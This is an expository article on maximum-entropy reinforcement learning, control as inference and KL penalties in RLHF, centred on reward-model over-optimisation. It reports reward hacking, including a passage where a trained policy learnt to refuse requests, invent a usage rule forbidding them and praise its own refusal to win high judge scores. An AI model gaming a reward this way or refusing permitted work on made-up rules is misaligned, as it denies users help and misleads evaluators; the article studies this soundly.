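# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, control as inference and reward uncertainty in language models

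## Learned rewards, over-optimisation and the two common penalties

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a term to the objective that grows with the randomness of the system's choices, so a system that can earn nearly the same reward in several ways keeps using all of them. Finding the best behaviour under this objective is the same problem as computing a probability distribution over behaviour, a view called control as inference.

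Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, using a reward estimated by another neural network. That network learns from judgements about which of two responses is better, and its estimates contain errors. With enough optimisation, the language model starts to gain reward by exploiting these errors. This raises the questions of whether a randomness term protects the model against a faulty reward, and whether it leaves the model in any sense uncertain about what the reward should have been.

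### From a language model to a trained policy

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along the way gives the probability of a complete response y to a prompt x:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning terms, this makes the model a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here, the action is the whole response. Some algorithms treat each token as an action instead, but the reward model still usually gives a score only once, at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

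Pretraining teaches the model to imitate text from the internet. Korbak (2024) explains in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that a model that imitates this text well also reproduces the insults, falsehoods and private information in it. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write good responses to a range of prompts, and developers train the model further to imitate these responses. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model, called the reference model, π0.

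Then developers build a reward model. They sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better, and they repeat this many thousands of times. To turn the choices into scores they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that

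P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people choose the better response 73% of the time, and a lead of three points 95%. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. The number that comes out is the proxy reward. The true reward, what the designers actually want, remains unobserved.

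In the last step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high scores more likely. In one common family of algorithms, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the reward model mistakenly scores a bad response above that average, the update makes it more probable.

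### Entropy, KL divergence and the two objectives

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y)·log π(y)

If a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, a policy that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of log 2, the maximum for two outcomes. This is 0.693 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.325 nats, and a policy that always answers A has an entropy of zero.

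The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π0(y)]

If the reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two outcomes and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so their order matters.

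Each quantity gives a way to limit how strongly the policy optimises reward. In both objectives below, the expectation E is over responses drawn from the policy, and the temperature α sets the weight of the extra term.

Entropy bonus: maximise E[r(x, y)] + α·H(π)

KL penalty: maximise E[r(x, y)] − α·KL(π‖π0)

The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)/α) under the first objective and to π0(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/α) under the second. The entropy bonus favours a uniform distribution over responses, while the KL penalty favours staying close to the reference model π0. Suppose response B is gibberish and the reference model gives it a probability of 0.01. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B receives the largest possible entropy bonus, 0.693α, under the first objective, but a KL penalty of 1.61α under the second.

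Expanding the logarithm gives −KL(π‖π0) = H(π) + E[log π0(y|x)]. The KL penalty therefore contains an entropy bonus and a second term that favours responses to which the reference model gave high probability. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF, gives the penalty two purposes that match these terms. The penalty "acts as an entropy bonus", which keeps the policy exploring and stops it from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, also includes a KL penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

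The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are almost equally simple to implement. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) build both into the reward. For the KL penalty, they subtract α·[log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x)] from the score of each sampled response. For the entropy bonus, they subtract only α·log π(y|x), divided by the length of the response, because otherwise the policy could increase the bonus just by producing longer responses.

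### How the true reward rises and then falls

Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. In practice, according to Lambert's lecture slides on RLHF, the training reward climbs and the run seems healthy, but separate evaluations peak and then decline, and the answers become verbose and confident without becoming more helpful.

Measuring this with people is expensive, since every point on the curve needs new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward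 models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies while recording both the proxy and gold scores.

They optimised the proxy score with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples and a small proxy, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, the winner was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic (at 30,000 samples the gold score was back up at 0.55, for an answer about potholes), but the average over many questions followed a smooth curve.

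Gao and colleagues plotted that average against d, the square root of KL(π‖π0). For reinforcement learning they fitted

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d),

where R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants (the paper writes them α and β, but they have nothing to do with the temperature). The gain rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and is back to zero at a distance e ≈ 2.7 times as large, which is a KL divergence about 7.4 times that of the peak. The formula cannot be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. For best-of-n the curve was a parabola, d·(a − b·d). They had settled on that form with data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000.

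Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their peak came later and was higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. Policy size had little effect on the peak's position, which was at nearly the same distance for models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where a pattern it had learnt, such as "longer answers are better", stops being true. They do so because ordinary noise would not explain why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold reward, but by less than the proxy score. With equal variances, the gold reward would rise by half as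 much on average.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty coefficient α, which they had set to 0 in their other reinforcement learning experiments. The penalty increased the proxy reward that the policy reached at a given KL distance, but did not measurably increase the gold reward. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance, and a stronger penalty only made them stop sooner along it, much as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and that PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy, which slows the drift even without an explicit penalty.

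### What later measurements confirm and change

The shape of the curve has proved fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The study used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

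Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge, and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters as proxies, which gave a score from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their gold scores peaked and then dropped. Larger proxy judges delayed the drop. A KL penalty did not prevent it at any of the four weights they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

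Other results complicate the claim that the penalty's weight hardly matters. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that tuning the weight raised the gold score PPO achieved, although retraining the reward model as the policy shifted raised it more. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues. If the penalty determines where along the curve a run stops, a well-chosen weight will stop it near the peak without raising the curve.

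Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a weaker pull towards the reference model was better across the range they tested. They trained story-writing models with an online form of DPO. Cutting the strength of that pull from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122 Elo points (the scale used to rank chess players), though not in perfectly even steps. The recorded KL distances at those peaks were below one nat, so the runs may well have ended while the gold rating was still rising. Their other main result was that reward models that agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed test set usually trained worse policies, so a reward model's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will withstand optimisation.

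Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of the amount of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplies one. It proves that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL distance the policy may travel. Up to about K = log M, moving further can increase the gain. Beyond that, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and moving further only adds risk. Because of the logarithm, more data raises the limit on the gain slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range of the paper's experiments, raises √log M by only about 40%. The measured peaks fit the law closely, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy, and far better than they fit growth in √M, though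 plain log M fitted almost as well for that proxy. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the results apply to ideal optimisation and not yet to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

A weakness of all these experiments is that the gold judge is itself a model. A rising gold score is therefore only weak evidence that a policy has not been over-optimised, though a falling one is good evidence that it has. When Liu and colleagues switched to judges that reason before they score, the gold scores of the resulting policies kept rising, but the researchers read the outputs and found that one policy had learnt to refuse the request, invent a usage rule that forbade it, and append a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave this high marks, as did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark of creative writing, where the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of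 the time. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line.

### The appeal of an entropy bonus

A policy that drives a flawed score to its extreme behaves as though the score were certainly right. If a model accounted for uncertainty about its reward, a very high score might be an error, so it would make sense to spread probability over many responses that look good, and perhaps also to defer to people who know better. An entropy bonus looks like an easy way to get such a model. It adds one term to the objective, requires no second reward model or new comparisons, and directly opposes collapse onto a few top-scoring responses. Control as inference strengthens this impression because it describes the resulting policy as a posterior, which statisticians use to express uncertainty. Çağatan and Akgün also note that researchers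 already favour maximum-entropy methods partly because they can make decisions more robust.

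## Why maximising reward plus entropy is the same as minimising a KL divergence

In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a probability distribution (the prior), makes an observation, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the updated distribution (the posterior). Control as inference takes the reference model π0 as the prior and constructs an artificial observation from the reward. A few lines of algebra show that the resulting posterior is exactly the policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty. With a uniform prior, the posterior is the policy that maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus.

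### The reward as evidence

Fix a prompt x and leave it out of the notation. Let O be a variable that equals 1 if a response is "optimal" and 0 if it is not, and let the probability of optimality grow exponentially with the reward:

p(O = 1 | y) ∝ exp(r(y)/α)

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, the standard tutorial on the subject, grants that this may at first look "peculiar and arbitrary". The justification is what follows from it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each response by the probability of the observation O = 1 given that response, then rescales so that the total is 1:

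π*(y) = p(y | O = 1) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/α)

This is the tilted distribution, a term Murphy (2025) also uses in *Reinforcement Learning*. It shifts the reference model's probability towards responses that score well. The derivation treats the reward function r as known, and whether the result expresses any doubt about r is a separate question.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so exp(r(y)/α) can be a probability only if no reward is positive. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing the normalised distribution, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward model is therefore harmless here. The scale of the scores does matter, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α.

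For some rewards, O has a literal meaning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At α = 1, p(O = 1 | y) is then simply the probability that y is inoffensive, and the tilted distribution is what the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. For the scores of a learned reward model, O is only a device, but the ratio between two responses still has a concrete reading:

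π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/α)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the predicted odds that a person prefers a to b. Tilting multiplies the reference model's odds of a over b by these preference odds when α = 1, and by their square when α = 0.5.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The first is ordinary, the second is better, and the third is worthless but exploits an error in the reward model. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 5, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0.

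Rejection sampling is one way to draw from the tilted distribution. It draws a response y from the reference model and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − 5)/α). At α = 1, it keeps the first response 1.8% of the time, the second 5.0% of the time and the third every time. Out of 100,000 draws, about 1,282 copies of the first response, 1,489 of the second and 100 of the third remain. The flawed third response rises from 0.1% of the draws to 3.5% of those kept. The better second response also rises, from 29.9% to 51.9%, and the mean true reward rises from 1.30 to 1.48.

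Halving α makes the filter much stricter. About 23 samples of the first response, 74 of the second and all 100 of the third now pass. The flawed response makes up about 51% of these, and the mean true reward falls to 0.87, well below that of the untrained reference model.

The ratio formula shows why the reference model protects against the flawed response at α = 1 but not at α = 0.5. The flawed response scores three points higher than the better one, so the reward model predicts odds of 20 to 1 that people would prefer it. The reference model favours the better response by 299 to 1. At α = 1, combining the two leaves the better response favoured by about 15 to 1. At α = 0.5, the preference odds are squared to about 403 to 1, which exceeds 299 to 1, so the flawed response becomes the more likely one.

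Between these two settings, the example reproduces the over-optimisation curve. Lowering α always raises the mean proxy reward. The mean true reward peaks at about 1.49 near α = 0.92, then declines, and drops below the reference model's 1.30 once α is less than about 0.62. The curve comes from exact tilted distributions at different temperatures, without any training.

### From the posterior to the training objective

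So far, the tilted distribution has come from Bayes' rule, with no mention of maximising anything. To connect it to training, take the objective with a KL penalty and rewrite it in four lines. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, print the proof in nearly this form:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − α·Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π0(y)]

= α·Σ π(y)·log[π0(y)·exp(r(y)/α) / π(y)]

= α·Σ π(y)·log[Z·π*(y) / π(y)]

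= α·log Z − α·KL(π‖π*)

The second line moves the reward inside the logarithm, using r(y) = α·log exp(r(y)/α). The third substitutes Z·π*(y) for π0(y)·exp(r(y)/α), which is equal to it by the definition of π*. The fourth takes the constant log Z out of the sum, leaving a KL divergence with a minus sign.

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and α, but not on the policy being trained, so maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). That divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, which makes the tilted distribution π* the only optimum. The divergence in the last line measures how far the policy is from this target, unlike the penalty in the first line, which measures how far it is from the reference model.

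The last line also shows exactly how far a policy's J falls below the maximum. In the example at α = 1, the maximum is log Z = 1.449. The untrained reference model has a mean proxy reward of 1.303 and no penalty, so it falls short by 0.146, which is its KL divergence to the tilted distribution. A policy that always gives the flawed response has a proxy reward of 5 but a penalty of log 1000 = 6.91, so its J is −1.91, lower than the untrained model's 1.303.

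Maximising J is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior that is too complicated to compute by searching a family of simpler distributions for the one with the lowest KL divergence to the posterior. Here the family consists of every distribution the neural network can represent. After the shift that makes all rewards zero or negative, J/α is an evidence lower bound. It never exceeds log p(O = 1), the log probability that a response from the reference model is optimal, and equals it only at the posterior.

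As α shrinks to zero, the penalty disappears and the tilted distribution puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or divides it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse" and point out that a perfect reward would not prevent it. If one story really were the best, a policy that maximised reward alone would write only that story. They cite loss of fluency or diversity after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. When α is very large, the tilted distribution approaches the reference model.

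### Two priors and the same algebra

Nothing in the derivation required π0 to be a language model. Let it be the uniform distribution u, which gives each of N possible responses a probability of 1/N. Then

KL(π‖u) = log N − H(π),

and the objective becomes E[r(y)] + α·H(π) − α·log N. The last term is a constant, so what is left to maximise is expected reward plus an entropy bonus. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is thus KL-penalised training with a reference model that gives every response the same probability.

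Conversely, as Levine notes, a non-uniform prior can move into the reward, which becomes r(y) + α·log π0(y) and leaves only an entropy bonus. Formally, then, each objective is a special case of the other. In practice, they can lead to very different policies, as the three responses show:

| | Reference model | KL penalty, α = 1 | KL penalty, α = 0.5 | Entropy bonus, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 70.0% | 44.7% | 11.9% | 1.7% |
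| Better response | 29.9% | 51.9% | 37.5% | 4.7% |
| Flawed response | 0.1% | 3.5% | 50.6% | 93.6% |
| Mean proxy reward | 1.30 | 1.66 | 3.40 | 4.79 |
| Mean true reward | 1.30 | 1.48 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

With an entropy bonus at α = 1, the flawed response gets about 94% of the probability. A uniform prior gives it and the better response the same starting probability, so nothing offsets its predicted odds of 20 to 1 over the better response. In the KL-penalised version, only the reference model kept the flawed response's probability down.

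A second difference is that, by the ratio formula, the KL penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for responses with equal rewards, whereas an entropy bonus makes those responses equally likely. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) applies this property of the KL penalty to agents, where many different texts can amount to the same action, such as the same tool call. If reward and consequences depend only on the action, the best KL-penalised policy changes how often it takes each action but keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the texts that express it.

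### Choosing one token at a time

A language model generates a response token by token and has no list of complete responses to reweight. The equivalence still holds in this sequential setting, and the sequential version shows how a reward at the end of a response affects the choice of its first token.

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) sets the problem up this way. Appending token a to state s always leads to the same next state s′, and the reward is zero until the final token. The best policy then satisfies three equations:

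Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α·log Σ π0(a|s)·exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s)·exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

These are the soft Bellman equations. Q(s, a) is the value of writing token a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. In the ordinary Bellman equations, V(s) is the largest of the Q values, which assumes that the best action will follow. The soft version replaces the maximum with an average of exponentials. The resulting value lies between the reference model's mean Q value and the maximum, and moves towards the maximum as α shrinks. With an entropy bonus, π0(a|s) drops out of the second and third equations. Murphy derives that version by maximising Σ π(a|s)·[Q(s, a) − α·log π(a|s)] subject to the probabilities summing to 1.

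The soft value V also has a meaning in inference. Up to a constant factor, exp(V(s)/α) is the probability that the finished response will be optimal if the reference model writes the rest of it. Computing V from the last token back to the first is the same calculation as backward message passing, which statisticians use to infer hidden states from a sequence of observations.

For example, suppose that the ordinary response starts with one token, while the better and the flawed response share another. The reference model writes the shared token with probability 0.3, and the flawed response then follows in one case out of 300. At α = 1, the soft value after the shared token is 2.06, slightly above the average reward of 2.01. Before the first token, the soft value is log(0.7·exp(1) + 0.3·exp(2.06)) = 1.449, the same log Z as before. Under the third equation, the probability of the shared token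 rises from 30% to 55.3%, and the probability of the flawed ending after it rises from 0.33% to 6.3%. Multiplying the two new probabilities gives 3.5% for the flawed response, the same as reweighting complete responses.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* notes that, for a model that writes one token after another, the KL divergence between two distributions over complete responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An implementation can therefore apply the penalty token by token without changing the objective. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) adds that this holds only if later steps count as much as earlier ones. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, which makes the per-token and whole-response penalties differ.

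Some entropy bonuses do not fit these equations. Levine separates the maximum-entropy objective from entropy regularisation, a common heuristic that makes choices more random in the states the policy happens to visit. The maximum-entropy objective also rewards the policy for reaching states in which it will later have many good options. Subtracting α·log π(a|s) from the reward at every step gives the maximum-entropy objective, which is, if anything, easier to program than the heuristic. Çağatan and Akgün do this, except that they also divide by length.

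### Deterministic and random environments

The derivation above works because appending a token has a deterministic result. The only randomness in the response comes from the policy's choices, which training can change. The posterior over responses is therefore a policy that the model can carry out, and the inference is exact.

Most problems in robotics and games lack this property. In these problems, an action leads to one of several next states, with probabilities p(s′|s, a) that the policy cannot influence. Conditioning on O = 1 then changes the probabilities of the environment's events as well as those of the actions, which is unwanted. Murphy illustrates this with a lottery. Lottery winners are common among the people for whom things turned out best, but that does not mean a ticket is likely to win.

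In the equations, the effect appears in how Q treats the next state. Naive conditioning gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α·log E[exp(V(s′)/α)],

where the correct expression would be r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]. Exponentials of large values dominate an average, so one very good outcome can swamp many bad ones. Take a choice between a certain reward of 2 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.1 on average. At α = 1, the naive formula values it at log(0.99 + 0.01·exp(10)) = 5.40. Starting from equal prior probabilities, the naive policy gambles 97% of the time. Conditional on gambling and on O = 1, the inferred chance of winning is 99.6%. Unlikely disasters disappear from the calculation in the same way, which is why Levine warns that these policies can have disastrous results.

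Levine fixes this by restricting the search to distributions over trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that keep the environment's true probabilities and vary only the policy. The environment's terms then cancel from the KL divergence, which makes the objective expected reward plus entropy again and restores the correct expectation E[V(s′)]. In the lottery example, the policy now gambles 13% of the time.

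The answer is now the closest approximation to the exact posterior that an agent can achieve by changing only its own behaviour. In the example, the objective could reach 4.74, the log of the normalising constant, if the agent also controlled the lottery. Since it doesn't, the best achievable value is 1.45, however long the agent trains. So with random environments, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning still minimises a KL divergence, but the minimum is above zero.

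Prompts are random too, and naive conditioning would make easy prompts seem more common than they are. RLHF avoids this because its penalty compares the policy with the reference model separately for each prompt. The problem returns when a language model acts as an agent. Murphy notes that the effects of an agent's actions on outside systems may be random, and that some of these actions cannot be undone.

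*Agentic Monte Carlo* shows how easy this distinction is to miss. The method improves an agent without changing its weights, by running several copies in parallel and periodically dropping the unpromising runs and duplicating the promising ones. Hwang and colleagues tested it on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, where it beat prompting methods and, with enough copies, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their derivation treats the environment's transitions as part of the policy, while allowing tools to respond at random. The proof then holds because it maximises over all distributions of trajectories, including ones in which the tools behave differently. When a tool's response is random, the target distribution therefore favours runs in which the response was lucky. This does no harm in a simulator, where one can discard the unlucky runs, but an agent with a single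 attempt at an irreversible action would be relying on a lucky response it may not get.

### From optimal control to language models

Control theorists knew parts of this long before language models existed. Levine traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how an algorithm for estimating the state of a system from noisy measurements also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Gregory Cooper and Ross Shachter later extended the connection to general decision problems. According to *What is value*, a paper on decision-making as inference, they replaced the reward with an auxiliary random variable, so that maximising reward meant maximising the likelihood of an observation. The variable O derives from this auxiliary variable.

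The KL divergence came in with Emanuel Todorov's work from 2006 onwards. Todorov studied systems that drift on their own according to some passive dynamics, and let the controller choose the probabilities of the next state directly, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the passive dynamics. This makes the Bellman equation much easier to solve. With z(s) = exp(V(s)/α), the soft Bellman equations reduce to

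z(s) = exp(r(s)/α) · Σ p0(s′|s)·z(s′),

where p0 is the passive dynamics. The equation is linear in z, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation contains a maximum. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* applies the method to steering a mobile robot. For a robot, letting the controller choose the next state's probabilities is a strong assumption, since motors and friction get in the way. For a language model it is literally true, because choosing a token is choosing the next state. The reference model takes the place of the passive dynamics.

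Bert Kappen had reached a similar result for continuous systems in 2005. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the entire cost of a trajectory as one KL divergence, whereas Todorov had found the divergence inside the Bellman equation. Their optimum is the passive dynamics multiplied by the exponential of the negative cost, and its cost is −log Z. Apart from the sign convention, this is the tilted distribution. In one of their demonstrations, the task is to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. Left and right are equally good, and the optimal solution gives them equal probability on the first move.

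In 2010, Brian Ziebart worked on the inverse problem of finding a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. His principle of maximum causal entropy is equivalent to the version of control as inference that leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Marc Toussaint had used approximate message passing for planning, and he wrote *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) with Konrad Rawlik and Sethu Vijayakumar. Levine's tutorial put these approaches into one notation, showed that they share an objective, and connected them to the deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

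Korbak and colleagues applied the result to RLHF. Developers had used the KL penalty for several years, mostly because it worked, and Korbak and colleagues explained its form. If the aim is to update a language model on the evidence in a reward function, the penalty is what makes training approximate the posterior.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as letting one first decide which distribution the model should have, and then independently decide how to sample from it.

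The target need not come from an exponentiated reward. If a chatbot must never swear, we can make the target from the reference model by setting the probability of every response that contains a swear word to zero and rescaling the rest. No finite reward gives this target, since exp(r(y)/α) is always positive.

The approximation need not come from reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged but has to generate responses that it then discards. Fine-tuning does extra computation once, during training, to avoid that waste later, which Murphy calls amortising the sampling. Nobody finds the optimum by listing every response, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so we have to measure how close training comes to it.

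Generative distributional control minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π*‖π). The two directions have the same solution if the policy can match the target exactly, but their solutions can differ greatly if it cannot. In Levine's example, the actions −1 and +1 are good, the action 0 is bad, and the policy can have only one peak. Minimising KL(π*‖π) centres the peak on 0, the worst choice, because the policy has to cover both good actions. Minimising KL(π‖π*), as reinforcement learning does, centres the peak on one good action and leaves the other uncovered. Correspondingly, Murphy mentions that a fine-tuned model can lose diversity and some of its earlier abilities.

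Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They reason that maximising reward without a divergence leads to collapse, while minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works well, so the divergence must be responsible for the success. In his thesis, Korbak adds that RLHF is a special case of matching a target distribution, and that the general method covers targets RLHF cannot express. The point about generality is sound. But for the KL-penalised objective, maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the divergence, and this equivalence cannot establish which of the two is the real explanation.

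They also note that their account gives little guidance on choosing α and does not explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The tilted distribution partly explains this square-root relationship. When α is large, the gain in mean proxy reward is approximately v/α, where v is the variance of the reward under the reference model, and the divergence is approximately v/(2α²). The gain is therefore about √(2·v·KL). This holds only for ideal policies that have not moved far from the reference model.

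Because the two decisions are separate, a developer can fail in two ways, by choosing a bad target or by missing a good one. In the three-response example at α = 0.5, the target is bad. A perfect optimiser would reach it and achieve a mean true reward of 0.87, while an optimiser that barely moved from the reference model would achieve close to 1.30. The equivalence guarantees that the optimum of KL-penalised training is the posterior defined by the proxy reward, so if the proxy is wrong, better inference brings the policy closer to the wrong distribution.

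## Whether a random policy is an uncertain agent

A policy's probabilities describe how often the model writes each response, and they need not match anyone's degree of belief that the response is good. A policy that spreads its probability over several responses may therefore look like the policy of an agent that is unsure which response people want, even when there is no such uncertainty. Someone can act at random without being uncertain, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two restaurants they know for certain are equally good. A doctor who is only 60% sure of a diagnosis may still prescribe the same drug to every patient with those symptoms. The doctor's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that more evidence could reduce it.

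### One number per response

Control as inference, in its standard form, treats the reward as known. Suppose response A is certainly worth 1, while response B is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. The formula exp(r(y)/α) uses a single reward for each response, and the obvious choice for B is its average, which is also 1. With an entropy bonus, the policy then gives A and B the same probability at every temperature, and it would do the same if B were equally likely to be worth 101 or −99.

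An agent that took its uncertainty into account would often treat A and B differently. If it could try B, see the result and then choose again many times, it would start with B, because it could stay with B if the reward was 3 and go back to A otherwise. If a bad result did lasting harm, it would choose A. It would have no preference only if it had to answer once and cared only about the average reward.

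The amount of evidence behind a score doesn't affect the policy either. A reward model trained on 600 comparisons and one trained on 300,000 might both give two responses scores of 2 and 1, though the scores from the smaller dataset deserve much less trust. At α = 1, the policy picks the worse response 27% of the time in both cases. It would do the same if the designers knew that the true rewards were 2 and 1.

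### A hidden target and unlimited attempts

The best case for a link between randomness and uncertainty comes from *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019). When the reward is known, some deterministic policy is always optimal, yet maximum-entropy algorithms, which produce random policies, often work well. Eysenbach and Levine look for a problem whose exact solution is the random policy, and find one in which the reward is hidden from the agent.

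In the language of responses, the problem is as follows. Exactly one response y* is correct. The agent does not know which, but it has a belief p(y), the probability that y is the correct one. It writes a response, and if this is wrong, it tries again with the same target, for as long as it takes. The aim is to minimise the expected number of attempts. A policy that writes y* with probability π(y*) needs 1/π(y*) attempts on average, so the quantity to minimise is

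Σ p(y)/π(y), subject to Σ π(y) = 1.

Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) equal to the same constant makes p(y)/π(y)² constant, so π(y) ∝ √p(y). A maximum-entropy policy has π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/α). The two policies match if r(y) = (α/2)·log p(y), which is half the log of the belief when α = 1.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the need for randomness with a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the same jar may never find it. Suppose the agent believes that the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the best random policy looks left two thirds of the time:

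| Strategy | Success on the first attempt | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always look left | 80% | Infinite |
| Look left 80% of the time | 68% | 2.0 |
| Look left 67% of the time | 60% | 1.8 |
| Look left first, then right | 80% | 1.2 |

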